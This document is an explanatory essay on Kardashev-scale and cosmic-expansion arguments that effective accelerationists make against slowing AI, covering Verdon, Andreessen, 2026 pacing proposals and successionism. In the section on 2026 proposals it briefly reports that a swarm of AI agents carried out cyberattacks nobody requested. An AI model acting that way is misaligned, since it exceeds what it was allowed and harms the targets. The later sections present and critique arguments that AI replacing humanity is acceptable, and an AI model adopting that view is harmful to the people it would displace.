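# Kardashev-scale and cosmic-expansion arguments against slowing AI

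## The Kardashev scale, effective accelerationism and proposals to slow AI

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by whether they use roughly the power supply of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to aid the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and people now also use it in arguments about artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism (usually written e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and with little regulation. Its founders see climbing the scale as civilisation's purpose and advanced AI as the means. They object to slowing AI because they think it would delay the climb or perhaps prevent it. Some opponents want the same spacefaring future but think haste endangers it, while others deny that the distant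 future should settle the question.

### What the scale measures

Kardashev wanted to know what radio astronomers should look for. He assumed that a civilisation would spend some fraction of its power on communication, so the heaviest users of power would be the easiest to detect. He defined three types of civilisation by their power use. Type I was close to the level of Earth at the time, using about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II would use 4 × 10²⁶ W, the whole output of the Sun, and Type III 4 × 10³⁷ W, the output of the roughly 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way. He supposed that humanity's consumption would keep growing by 1 percent a year, which would take it to Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800.

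The American astronomer Carl Sagan came across the scale in 1973 and thought the gaps between the types too wide to be useful. He filled them with a formula, in which P is the power that a civilisation uses, in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

This puts Type I at 10¹⁶ W, Type II at 10²⁶ W and Type III at 10³⁶ W. Each type uses ten billion times the power of the one below it, and each rise of 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold increase in power. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ W, which has a logarithm of 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73. The same arithmetic gives 0.66 for Kardashev's figure from the early 1960s, so a fivefold rise in consumption over some sixty years raised K by only 0.07. Humanity uses one five-hundredth of the power of a Type I civilisation, a larger gap than 0.73 suggests because the scale is logarithmic.

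That fraction holds only for Sagan's definition of Type I, and at least two others are in use. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, uses Type I to mean the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 2 × 10¹⁷ W, which is the most common definition today.

| Threshold for Type I | Power | K by Sagan's formula | Humanity's present use as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev: world consumption around 1964 | 4 × 10¹² W | 0.66 | 500% |
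| Sagan: a round number | 10¹⁶ W | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Verdon: all sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.13 | 0.01% |

By Kardashev's own definition, humanity was already a Type I civilisation when he wrote and has long since passed the threshold, but by Verdon's it still has to multiply its power use ten thousand times. Claims about how soon AI could bring "Type I" mean little unless we know which definition the speaker is using. The definitions differ much less for the higher types. Sagan's Type II, for example, is within a factor of four of the Sun's actual output.

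The scale also doesn't measure how well a civilisation is doing. Sagan added a second axis for the amount of information a civilisation holds, with letters that start at A (10⁶ bits) and rise by factors of ten. He placed the humanity of 1973 at 0.7 H. A civilisation may rise far on this axis without using much more power. The astronomer John Barrow proposed a reverse scale that ranks civilisations by their control of ever smaller things (genes, molecules, atoms), because humans have found it cheaper to extend their powers in that direction. Donald Tarter, a researcher in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, similarly supposed that a civilisation built on nanotechnology would not need ever more energy.

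Kardashev was less committed to expansion than his scale suggests. In 1980 he offered two reasons why a very advanced civilisation might not have spread across the universe: it might gain nothing by taking up more space, or it might prefer to stay put and look for new laws of nature. In 1997 he put the probability of the complete colonisation of space at zero, reasoning that the colonists would already be here. In his 1985 models he assumed that social conflict could not stop a supercivilisation's development, but by 1997 he saw a 10 percent probability that every civilisation destroys itself before making contact with another. Sagan called humanity's present level, around 0.7, "technological adolescence", the stage at which a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself.

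### Effective accelerationism

Verdon is a Canadian who worked on quantum machine learning at Google and then at X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2023 interview, he traces the movement to late 2021 and early 2022. He had opened an anonymous Twitter account under the name Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon) to try out ideas without having to answer for them. He thought pessimism about technology was spreading because algorithms amplified it, and that it was harmful in itself because people who expect a bad future help bring it about. He wanted to use the same algorithms to spread optimism. With a second anonymous writer, Bayeslord, he wrote a manifesto that bases the case for growth on thermodynamics.

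Effective accelerationism launched publicly in May 2022 with a tweet from Beff Jezos and a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the first responses ranged from welcome to bafflement, and Verdon admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Accelerationism is an older current of thought, associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, in which intensifying capitalism and technology remake society. "Effective" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists had come to see AI as a threat to human survival.

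Until 2023 e/acc had a small audience. Then ChatGPT's success drew public attention to AI, and prominent researchers began to call for a pause, which gave the movement a specific proposal to oppose. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers read as a statement of the movement's views. The movement's founders disputed the charge that they were indifferent to safety. The New Atlantis reported that both Verdon and Bayeslord had repeatedly backed work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called "reliability engineering", but rejected fear as the guide to policy. On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Beff Jezos account, partly by matching recordings of his voice.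 By then the account had about 50,000 followers, and Verdon had left Alphabet to found Extropic, which designs physics-based chips for AI.

In 2026 the movement's aims have powerful supporters, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to e/acc itself. After Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election, several technology investors and executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and at least one, Zynga founder Mark Pincus, named effective accelerationism when he did so. On 29 September 2026 Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six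 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Yet the same administration has moved some way from the hands-off policy that e/acc supporters want. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force has given frontier developers (the companies building the most capable models) until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describe the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release. The movement's politics have changed too. In its early days, an informal Twitter poll found followers split about evenly between left and right, but in November 2026 Verdon accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

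### What slowing AI means in December 2026

A slowdown here means any deliberate slowing of AI development, whether by regulation, by companies pacing themselves or by a pause. The best-known proposal is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It called on laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the pause did not happen.

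The leading proposals of late 2026 come from the AI industry as well as its critics, and they mostly avoid the word "pause". Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their dangers. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach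 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, turned these ideas into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He still describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps on its own. It has paused model launches and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice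 because the competition is so close. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Three bills before Congress would go further than voluntary measures. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, is the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the government's AI testing centre set "bounds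 on the rate of growth in capabilities" and so, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

Some people who want a slowdown distrust this version of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, and asks whether an industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race. Verdon voiced a similar suspicion from the e/acc side in 2023, when he said that established AI companies stood to gain from safety rules that would keep out competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and doubts that careful engineering with moderate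 caution will be enough.

The measures differ greatly in length. Anthropic's waiting period lasts two weeks, and Amodei hopes for a year or two in total. A legal limit on the growth of capabilities would have no end date unless Congress set one. An accelerationist can object to all of these, but objecting to a delay of weeks is different from objecting to a policy that might become a permanent ban.

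### The argument in steps

Verdon told Fridman that he did not think "stagnation or slowing down" was an option, since life and civilisation naturally tend to grow. People in the movement seldom lay out the reasoning step by step. It combines a claim about value with claims about technology and history, and it depends on a judgement that usually goes unstated, that any safety gained by slowing down is worth less than the growth lost. Most accelerationists accept this easily because they consider the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible and trust competition among many AI systems to contain what risk there is. Given that judgement, the argument against slowing AI runs as follows.

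1. A civilisation does better as it commands more energy and more intelligence. Growth in these is either the goal itself or the best available measure of it.
2. Advanced AI is the way to that growth: the only way, on the strong version of the claim, and the fastest on the weaker one.
3. A slowdown delays the growth, or forfeits it for good.
4. Therefore a slowdown is wrong.

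## The accelerationist case in its own terms

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a manifesto that Verdon and Bayeslord published in July 2022, gives the fullest defence of the claim that a civilisation does better as it commands more energy and intelligence. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Verdon said that he wrote it in his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, when he wanted to try philosophy. The manifesto is a list of short points that he and Bayeslord admit they put together quickly, and readers must supply many of the connections themselves. With those supplied, the points form one argument that runs from the origin of life to expansion beyond the solar system and includes reasons not to regulate AI.

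### From free energy to intelligence

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Sunlight and food both contain it. When an organism uses it up, the energy ends as heat spread through the surroundings, which increases entropy (roughly, how far energy and matter have dispersed). They argue that life began when matter rearranged itself to extract energy from its environment and preserve its own pattern. They base this on dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that an outside energy source can drive matter into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Verdon said that a person, who eats and uses electricity, produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

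Verdon and Bayeslord then treat much of biology as a single process. They argue that living things reproduce because two organisms consume more free energy than one, and that evolution is matter getting better at copying itself. In their account, intelligence has a similar effect over shorter periods. Natural selection takes generations to fit a species to its surroundings, but an animal that recognises patterns can find a new source of food within a day. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

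If accelerationists are right, AI continues a process that has run since the first cells, and limiting AI also limits civilisation's ability to find energy. They use the same reasoning to answer one fear behind calls for such limits, that unconscious machines might displace conscious beings. They argue that evolution favours more capable minds because those minds find more resources, so "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones without regulation.

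### Markets as a form of intelligence

Organisms also combine into larger wholes, such as companies and states, which Verdon and Bayeslord call "meta-organisms". They note that under capitalism these compete for resources, which tend to go to the ones most useful to civilisation, and so conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Nick Land. A brain tries things and reinforces what worked. Investors similarly fund thousands of businesses, each a guess about what people want, then put more money into the profitable ones and let the rest close, without needing to understand the whole economy. By 2026 Verdon was calling capitalism "literally equivalent" to an AI algorithm.

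For AI policy, this means society already has a way to work out what the technology is good for and how safe it has to be. Verdon told Fridman that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He argued that businesses facing liability will avoid unreliable systems, so developers who want to sell to them will invest in reliability, and auditing firms will spring up because buyers need proof. Fridman raised a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon thought the figure arbitrary, because companies would spend whatever their customers' standards required. He compared the process to the domestication of wolves. People keep running the models that serve them well and drop the others, so over time the surviving models become more like dogs.

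Verdon accepts liability, which is a legal rule, so he isn't against all law on AI. He objects to rules that set in advance what developers may build, because he thinks they replace the judgement of everyone in the market with that of a few officials.

### Why variety matters and how regulation suppresses it

Verdon's most frequent argument against regulation concerns what he calls variance, the differences among competing companies, designs, ideas or cultures. Selection can only work on differences. Verdon and Bayeslord cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that ties the speed of adaptation to the variance in fitness. For example, if half of an industry's capital is in firms that grow by 10 percent a year and half in firms that grow by 30 percent, average growth is 20 percent. After a year the faster firms hold 54 percent of the capital and average growth has risen to 20.8 percent,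 although no firm has improved. If every firm had grown by 20 percent, the average would have stayed the same.

Verdon and Bayeslord write that "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance" and so slows progress towards more useful ones. They don't explain how, but the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, gives an example. Every developer would have to satisfy the same examiner. A harmless but unusual approach might never reach the market because the examiner had no way to assess it. Developers who expected this would stop trying unusual approaches. Verdon and Bayeslord would rather let people experiment with a new technology and see how it does in the market.

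In the 2026 interview, Verdon described this as a matter of exploration and exploitation, computer science terms for trying new options and repeating the best one found so far. He said a free market sends out many "walkers in the landscape of ideas", any of whom may find a new branch of technology. His own company, Extropic, is one of them. Its chips work on different principles from the chips that now run AI, and he thinks somebody should try such things whether or not they succeed, because nobody knows what they will lead to. He sees a natural experiment in the San Francisco Bay Area, where start-up founders in San Francisco accept many failures for a few enormous successes, while the AI-safety community in Berkeley, as he describes it, tries to reduce uncertainty.

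Hsu suggested that this community would accept as much variance as possible, provided that the chance of a disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions are also extreme and unpredictable events, and a society that prevents extreme events loses the inventions too. In his view, such a society also becomes rigid and breaks down when its circumstances change. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about whether he is right that a rule cannot prevent catastrophes without also preventing discoveries.

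### Why central control fails

Verdon and Bayeslord also doubt that regulators could steer AI well if they tried. Officials rely on simple models that capture the immediate effect of a new rule and perhaps the effect after that. But a society is a chaotic system in which small errors grow, and the people at the top see only part of it because information is lost on its way up a hierarchy. More surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because even a government that saw everything would have to reason with models that humans can understand, and Verdon and Bayeslord think no such model can capture anything so complex. In the long run, a society that can adapt will therefore overtake one whose government keeps it from changing.

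Central control is also fragile, since anyone who corrupts the people at the centre gains the whole system. Verdon draws here on quantum computing, his former field. Noise constantly disturbs the individual bits of a quantum computer, so engineers spread each piece of information over many bits to keep a local fault from destroying it. The best error-correction schemes work in layers, with each part dealing with the faults near it. Companies are organised in layers for a similar reason. A chief executive who took reports directly from 10,000 people could not absorb them all, and work would stall whenever the chief executive was away. When Verdon spoke to Fridman in December 2023, he had a recent example of fragility in OpenAI, which a handful of board members had nearly brought down a few weeks earlier.

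He also uses chaos to argue against predictions of disaster. If small uncertainties grow exponentially, nobody can work out the probability that AI will kill most of humanity, so any estimate of it would be an unreliable basis for a slowdown. He thinks people who try to estimate it are biased because evolution shaped the human brain to dwell on threats. He told Fridman that the only prior assumption he trusts is physics, which he reads as predicting growth.

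The one danger he does consider likely is that a few large companies, allied with a government, will control AI and, through it, what everyone else knows and thinks. He argues that history offers many examples of people abusing concentrated power, whereas the fear of hostile machines comes from science fiction. In his view, safety rules make this concentration more likely because they give a reason to restrict AI to a few approved developers. However safe a system is, someone can always demand slightly more safety and more surveillance to secure it.

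Verdon thinks slowing AI would reduce growth and also raise the risk he fears most, so he rejects the usual view that a slowdown trades some growth for some safety. He wants AI spread so widely that no one gets far ahead, which is why he supports open-source models. In late 2024 Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discussed his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American right to bear arms. In the 2026 interview he described it as a right for everyone to own computing power, alongside an extension of free speech to what machines write.

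### The will of the universe

A reader could accept this account of how the world works and still ask why anyone should help the process along. Verdon and Bayeslord answer that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", meaning the thermodynamic tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more free energy. They ask readers to have faith in the process of adaptation and to speed its approach to a limit often called the technocapital singularity. Reason quotes an online taunt in which Verdon says his opponents claim to be building an artificial god in the human image, while e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He told Fridman that such talk is partly a joke and that the movement has no robes or ceremonies, but he stated the underlying belief without irony, saying that adaptation produced us, that it is good, and that "we should keep it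 going".

Verdon gave Fridman two further reasons that don't depend on thermodynamics telling us what we should do. The first is that conscious life is rare and precious, and civilisation must grow to preserve it. A single accident could at any time end a civilisation confined to one planet, and spreading over many worlds would remove that danger. The second is the responsibility he feels to future people, since a larger civilisation could support more of them. On that reasoning, the loss from a slowdown includes everyone who will never live because civilisation didn't grow large enough to support them.

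Verdon and Bayeslord call holding humanity in a static equilibrium "a recipe for catastrophic failure", and they don't treat the human body as essential to what should go on growing. They also want civilisation to leave the solar system, because "most free energy lies outwards". They are right about the energy, since Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and the Sun is only one of the galaxy's billions of stars. If a civilisation's success depends on the free energy it can reach, almost all possible success lies elsewhere. Verdon and Bayeslord believe that intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware to get there, so AI would make the journey as well as help to engineer it. On this reasoning, a rule about the release of a chatbot can seem to affect whether civilisation spreads through the galaxy.

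Supporters can share the goal of cosmic expansion without accepting all the physics used to argue for it. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a long-time believer in space expansion agreed that humanity should align itself with the will of the universe and eventually move to new physical substrates. But he thought that explaining how life and consciousness arose would take new physics. He also wanted humans to settle the solar system this century "to keep the spirit alive".

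### How the Kardashev scale became the measure

The argument in the 2022 list rests entirely on free energy, and the word "Kardashev" never appears there. The scale appears in another post in the movement's newsletter, whose title is the question "what is e/acc" with an expletive added. Fridman read the post's four goals aloud to Verdon in 2023. The first is to increase the energy that humanity can harness ("climb the Kardashev gradient"), which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission. (A gradient, in mathematics, is the direction of steepest ascent.) The others are to promote the growth of population and the economy, to create artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), and to develop transport between planets and stars. The post calls general AI "the single greatest force multiplier in human history" and describes all four goals as interdependent.

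Verdon then connected the scale to the physics. He said that energy from the Sun drove life on Earth to find better ways of capturing it, and that the same principle applies elsewhere, so life can keep climbing the scale beyond Earth. He presented AI as a choice between building it, which would let humanity climb the scale and become multi-planetary, and imposing a "hard cutoff", which would give that up. When Fridman asked about a middle way, Verdon answered that companies and consumers would be cautious out of self-interest.

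He also explained why he would rather measure energy than happiness. He believes that effective altruists and accelerationists both want to do good but optimise different quantities. Effective altruists, as he sees them, count pleasure and suffering, and someone who maximises pleasure may end up with drugs, endless scrolling or a wire that stimulates the brain directly. He also considers economic output a poor measure, because the value of the currency keeps changing. He prefers energy because it is a physical quantity and there are few ways to cheat with it.

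By 2026 he had a deeper version of the same argument. He treats pleasure and pain as the body's noisy estimates of its chances of persisting, since pain warns an animal that it may die. He says it would be better to measure persistence itself, and that anything that persists has to capture free energy to maintain itself. For a civilisation, he measures this with the Kardashev scale, which he calls "this one metric of progress". He advises people to ask what they can do to move civilisation up the scale, as he did when he left quantum computing to build more efficient hardware for AI.

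In Verdon's argument, AI matters because it speeds up discovery. He pictures progress as a series of random strokes of genius, with each mind having some chance of one at any moment, so more minds working in parallel make more discoveries. Some of the cleverest people alive have worked on nuclear fusion without solving it, and the world has nowhere near enough engineers to make Mars habitable. He says the universe holds enormous rewards behind "a barrier of complexity", and that AI is the way through. In his view, even a slowdown that affected only software would delay every later step up the Kardashev scale, because each step depends on discoveries that more intelligence would have brought sooner.

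Near the end of the 2026 interview, he gave a formula for what he now calls the ultimate good, the total amount of intelligence in a civilisation:

total intelligence = power used × intelligence per watt

Climbing the Kardashev scale raises the first factor, power, and Extropic is working on the second, intelligence per watt. Verdon spoke of achieving 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. Humanity would have to multiply its power use by about the same amount to reach Type I as he defines it. By his formula, chips that efficient would add about as much intelligence as reaching Type I, without using any extra power. Power still matters in the long run if chips meet a physical limit, but Kardashev's scale ranks civilizations by power use, which is no longer the quantity Verdon values most.

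### What Verdon argues now

Verdon's message in the 2026 interview is still "accelerate or die," the phrase the investor Joe Lonsdale used as the title of an earlier conversation with him. In *Ep 76*, Lonsdale presented e/acc as a counterforce to people who want less growth or fear AI. The slogan covers two different predictions.

One accelerationist argument is about competition. Hsu imagined a world in which one region slowed AI down and another let it run, and said that the slower region would become irrelevant. Verdon agreed, arguing that all living things keep changing and that whatever stays the same gradually becomes unfit and dies out. Some people may refuse to climb the Kardashev scale, but others will climb it and leave them behind. In this version of the argument, the universe still fills with intelligence, and only the people who slowed down lose their place in it.

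The other prediction is of a permanent loss for everyone on the planet. Verdon compared two future Earths. On the one that keeps accelerating, people live long lives, much of the world's computing has moved into a swarm of satellites around the Sun, and there is a settlement on Mars. On the other, a world government has taken over the leading laboratories and uses a single AI to manufacture consent. That Earth has stopped developing, so it has no defence when an asteroid comes.

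He told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it, which fits the first prediction better than the second. He did allow for fluctuations, and a world government would presumably count as a very long one. He also thinks that people who resist progress can cause a great deal of needless suffering and oppression even if they eventually fail.

The same fear of world government shaped Verdon's view of a pause. As Hsu laid out the argument, if even Singapore stayed outside an agreement and went on building AI, Singapore would win, so a pause must cover the whole world, and whoever enforces it can control the rest of humanity. Verdon added that the enforcers would have to police every computer and every person in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge. When Greer asked whether he would want China to pause if the United States did, Verdon replied that the two countries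 might sign an agreement but would secretly carry on, because there is "too much upside". He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because he thinks they can only destroy, while intelligence mostly creates order. He also thinks a better AI is the best defence against someone else's harmful one.

This reasoning is strongest against a global pause with no end date. It is much weaker against a company delaying its own training run by six weeks, and against measures of that size Verdon relies on arguments about variety and the danger of concentrated power. He also accuses cautious companies of bringing about what they fear. He says Anthropic trained a model with cyberattacks in mind and then had to deal with one that was good at them. He would have preferred the company to build a generally intelligent system without dwelling on bad outcomes.

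Verdon says he favoured "pure decentralization" in the early days but now wants a balance. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a society, the top should send only a few simple instructions back down, much as the US Federal Reserve steers an economy with a single choice and leaves the rest to companies. He can imagine some AI regulation on that pattern, but he thinks none of the current proposals has the right scope, and he still advises legislators to hold off until people understand how the technology works. His views have changed less than he suggests, since he had already told Fridman in 2023 that the optimum lies somewhere between centralisation and decentralisation.

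His physics has moved further from the 2022 list, which is based on England's work. He now speaks mainly of systems that survive by predicting their surroundings, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and he is preparing formal papers with researchers from Friston's school.

Verdon also told Greer that social media pushed opinion towards two extremes, and that he saw only one of them represented in the Bay Area. He created Beff Jezos to occupy the other, even if his own opinions lay somewhere between safety and unfettered acceleration. This affects how literally to take the early texts. He now says he wants to debate his opponents and reach a synthesis with them, and he is pleased with what the extreme position achieved: "we won, right? At least for now."

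### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen reached much the same conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. He co-wrote the first widely used web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, about 5,200 words long, has sections on markets, energy and abundance. Its root idea is that "everything good is downstream of growth".

Andreessen's account of growth has three parts that reinforce one another. Markets and technology form what he calls, after Land, the techno-capital machine, which in a line quoted by Fortune (2023) "spirals continuously upward". Intelligence, above all AI, solves problems and raises productivity. Energy makes everything else possible, and he would raise everyone to the developed world's level of energy consumption and then multiply consumption by a thousand. He also thinks that Earth could hold 50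 billion people and that humanity will go on to settle other planets.

He gives no Kardashev number, but his programme, taken literally, would make humanity a Type I civilisation. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts, counting all fuels. A thousand times that for each of today's eight billion people comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ W, or 1.09 on Sagan's version of the scale. For 50 billion people it would be 4.5 × 10¹⁷ W, more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

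404 Media quotes Marc Andreessen as writing, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had nobody stopped its development, "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) took this as an argument against any pause. The argument assumes that AI will be able to save people who would otherwise die, for instance through better medicine, that a delay means some of them die before the help arrives, and that those who caused the delay are responsible for their deaths.

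Like Andreessen, Verdon and Bayeslord see the market as a machine for discovering what is useful, want to increase energy and intelligence together, and believe that a society that stops growing starts to die. Andreessen acknowledged the connection when he listed Beff Jezos among his "patron saints of techno-optimism".

Andreessen and the 2022 list differ on what growth is for. In the list, civilisation and intelligence matter as parts of a cosmic process in which humans may be a stage. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human" and that the machines work for us. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis described the manifesto's main point to Andreessen as optimism that technology and economic growth can improve people's lives. Andreessen doesn't derive his case from the laws of physics or tell people to follow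 the will of the universe. He thinks energy is good because it lets people live better and lets more people live.

Andreessen and Verdon therefore object to different things about a slowdown. Andreessen's argument is about people alive today, so someone who doesn't care about other galaxies can accept it. It counts against even a short delay, since people die every week of illnesses that AI might one day cure. The stakes in Verdon's argument are vastly larger, but they depend on how a slowdown changes civilisation's path over centuries, and neither he nor Bayeslord has estimated how a delay of a few months would change that path.

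## The case for AI as humanity's successor

The usual reason for caution about AI is that it might kill everyone. Human extinction would also stop civilisation from spreading through the galaxy, unless something else carried on the expansion. AI systems that outlived humanity might keep building power stations and spacecraft, perhaps faster than we would have. Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the main bearers of civilisation, would count that as continued progress up the Kardashev scale.

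The value of a slowdown depends partly on how good a future belonging to AI alone would be. Let V be the value of a future in which humanity settles space, and let s be the share of V that the AI future would have. A slowdown that lowers the chance of human extinction by d then saves d × (1 − s) × V. If d is two percentage points, the gain is 2 percent of V at s = 0 and 0.2 percent at s = 0.9. At s = 1 there is no gain apart from the lives of the people whom the AI would have killed.

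The same calculation shows how sure a successionist has to be to reject the slowdown. Even at s = 0.9, the slowdown is worthwhile if less than 0.2 percent of the future is lost to the delay. And s could be negative if the successors' lives were bad enough.

### What the founders wrote

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord deny any special loyalty to the "biological substrate" of living and thinking things. A substrate is the material a mind runs on, in our case brain tissue. They rely on substrate independence, the idea that a mind is defined by how its parts are organised, whatever they are made of, much as a game of chess is the same on a wooden board or a screen. They contrast their position with transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology. They argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe gains nothing by staying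 "perpetually anchored to the human form".

Their practical reason is the distance between stars. At Voyager 1's speed, the trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. Unlike a human body, a machine could switch itself off for the journey. Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, and Bayeslord recommend working directly on technology to move minds into machines.

They also predict that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as we now look back on geocentrism, the belief that the universe turns around the Earth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon added that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and that he had spent his career on quantum forms of intelligence that no brain could achieve. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because it treats human-level intelligence as general. He admitted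 that losing the central place is "a bit scary", but said that humanity survived the same loss in astronomy and went on to build satellites that warn of solar flares.

The other comparison is with evolution. Verdon and Bayeslord write that humans would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had been scared of "evolutionary forks" (in software, a fork is a copy that develops separately from the original).

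The comparisons to Copernicus and evolution do little to settle whether AI should replace humanity. Copernicus corrected a belief about where the Earth is, and nobody concluded from this that the Earth was expendable. Similarly, a person can accept that human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds and still object to their disappearance. We are glad that our ancestors did not prevent us from evolving, but this would not have given them a reason to let a rival species wipe out their children.

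### Replacement, merger or coexistence

Verdon's forecasts are milder than the 2022 list. When Fridman asked him whether AI would replace humans, he said that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, a process he thinks has already begun with phones. He also expects AI with no tie to biology to develop and coexist with augmented humans. He conceded that humans "may dilute ourselves" as AI workers multiply. He expects trade to keep the parties aligned, as it already does for companies, which he regards as superintelligences made of people and technology.

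He also sees no reason to reserve free speech for biological minds, and he expects AI systems to make good points about how to run civilisation. He told Fridman that death is useful, because a king who never died would stop the system from adapting, and that he expects better versions of himself to come along, whether genetic forks or some other kind. The accelerated Earth he described to Hsu in 2026 still had long-lived people on it.

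Verdon predicts merger and coexistence, but his theory doesn't guarantee either. He also told Fridman that civilisation will converge on whatever configuration of matter grows fastest, and that people can join in or go back to the forest. Fridman answered with an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied with his comparison to the domestication of wolves. He thought humans and AI together were a powerful combination, and said it was "not clear to me that pure AI would select out that combination".

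That is a weak defence of such an important point. Buyers can domesticate AI only while humans do most of the buying. The advantage of teams that mix humans and AI may also be temporary. For some years after 2005, a human with a computer could beat a computer alone at chess, but programs then became so strong that the human added almost nothing. If the same happened in companies, Verdon's principle of maximal growth would favour those without people.

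Supporters of e/acc need not accept any of this. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), diyhpl.us' transcript of an online conversation that March, Verdon said he had always had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". Andreessen described his accelerationism as a demand for more technology, economic growth and material progress after fifty years of stagnation, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon answered. The movement can therefore include both people who want AI to inherit the galaxy and people who, like Andreessen, want higher living standards.

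### The idea before and outside e/acc

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a hopeful case for AI as humanity's successor in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to match human intelligence within decades and then surpass it, until the human race was "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was not dismayed, because he thought humanity could be proud of its artificial children in the way that parents are proud of theirs, benefiting from their work for a time and then fading away.

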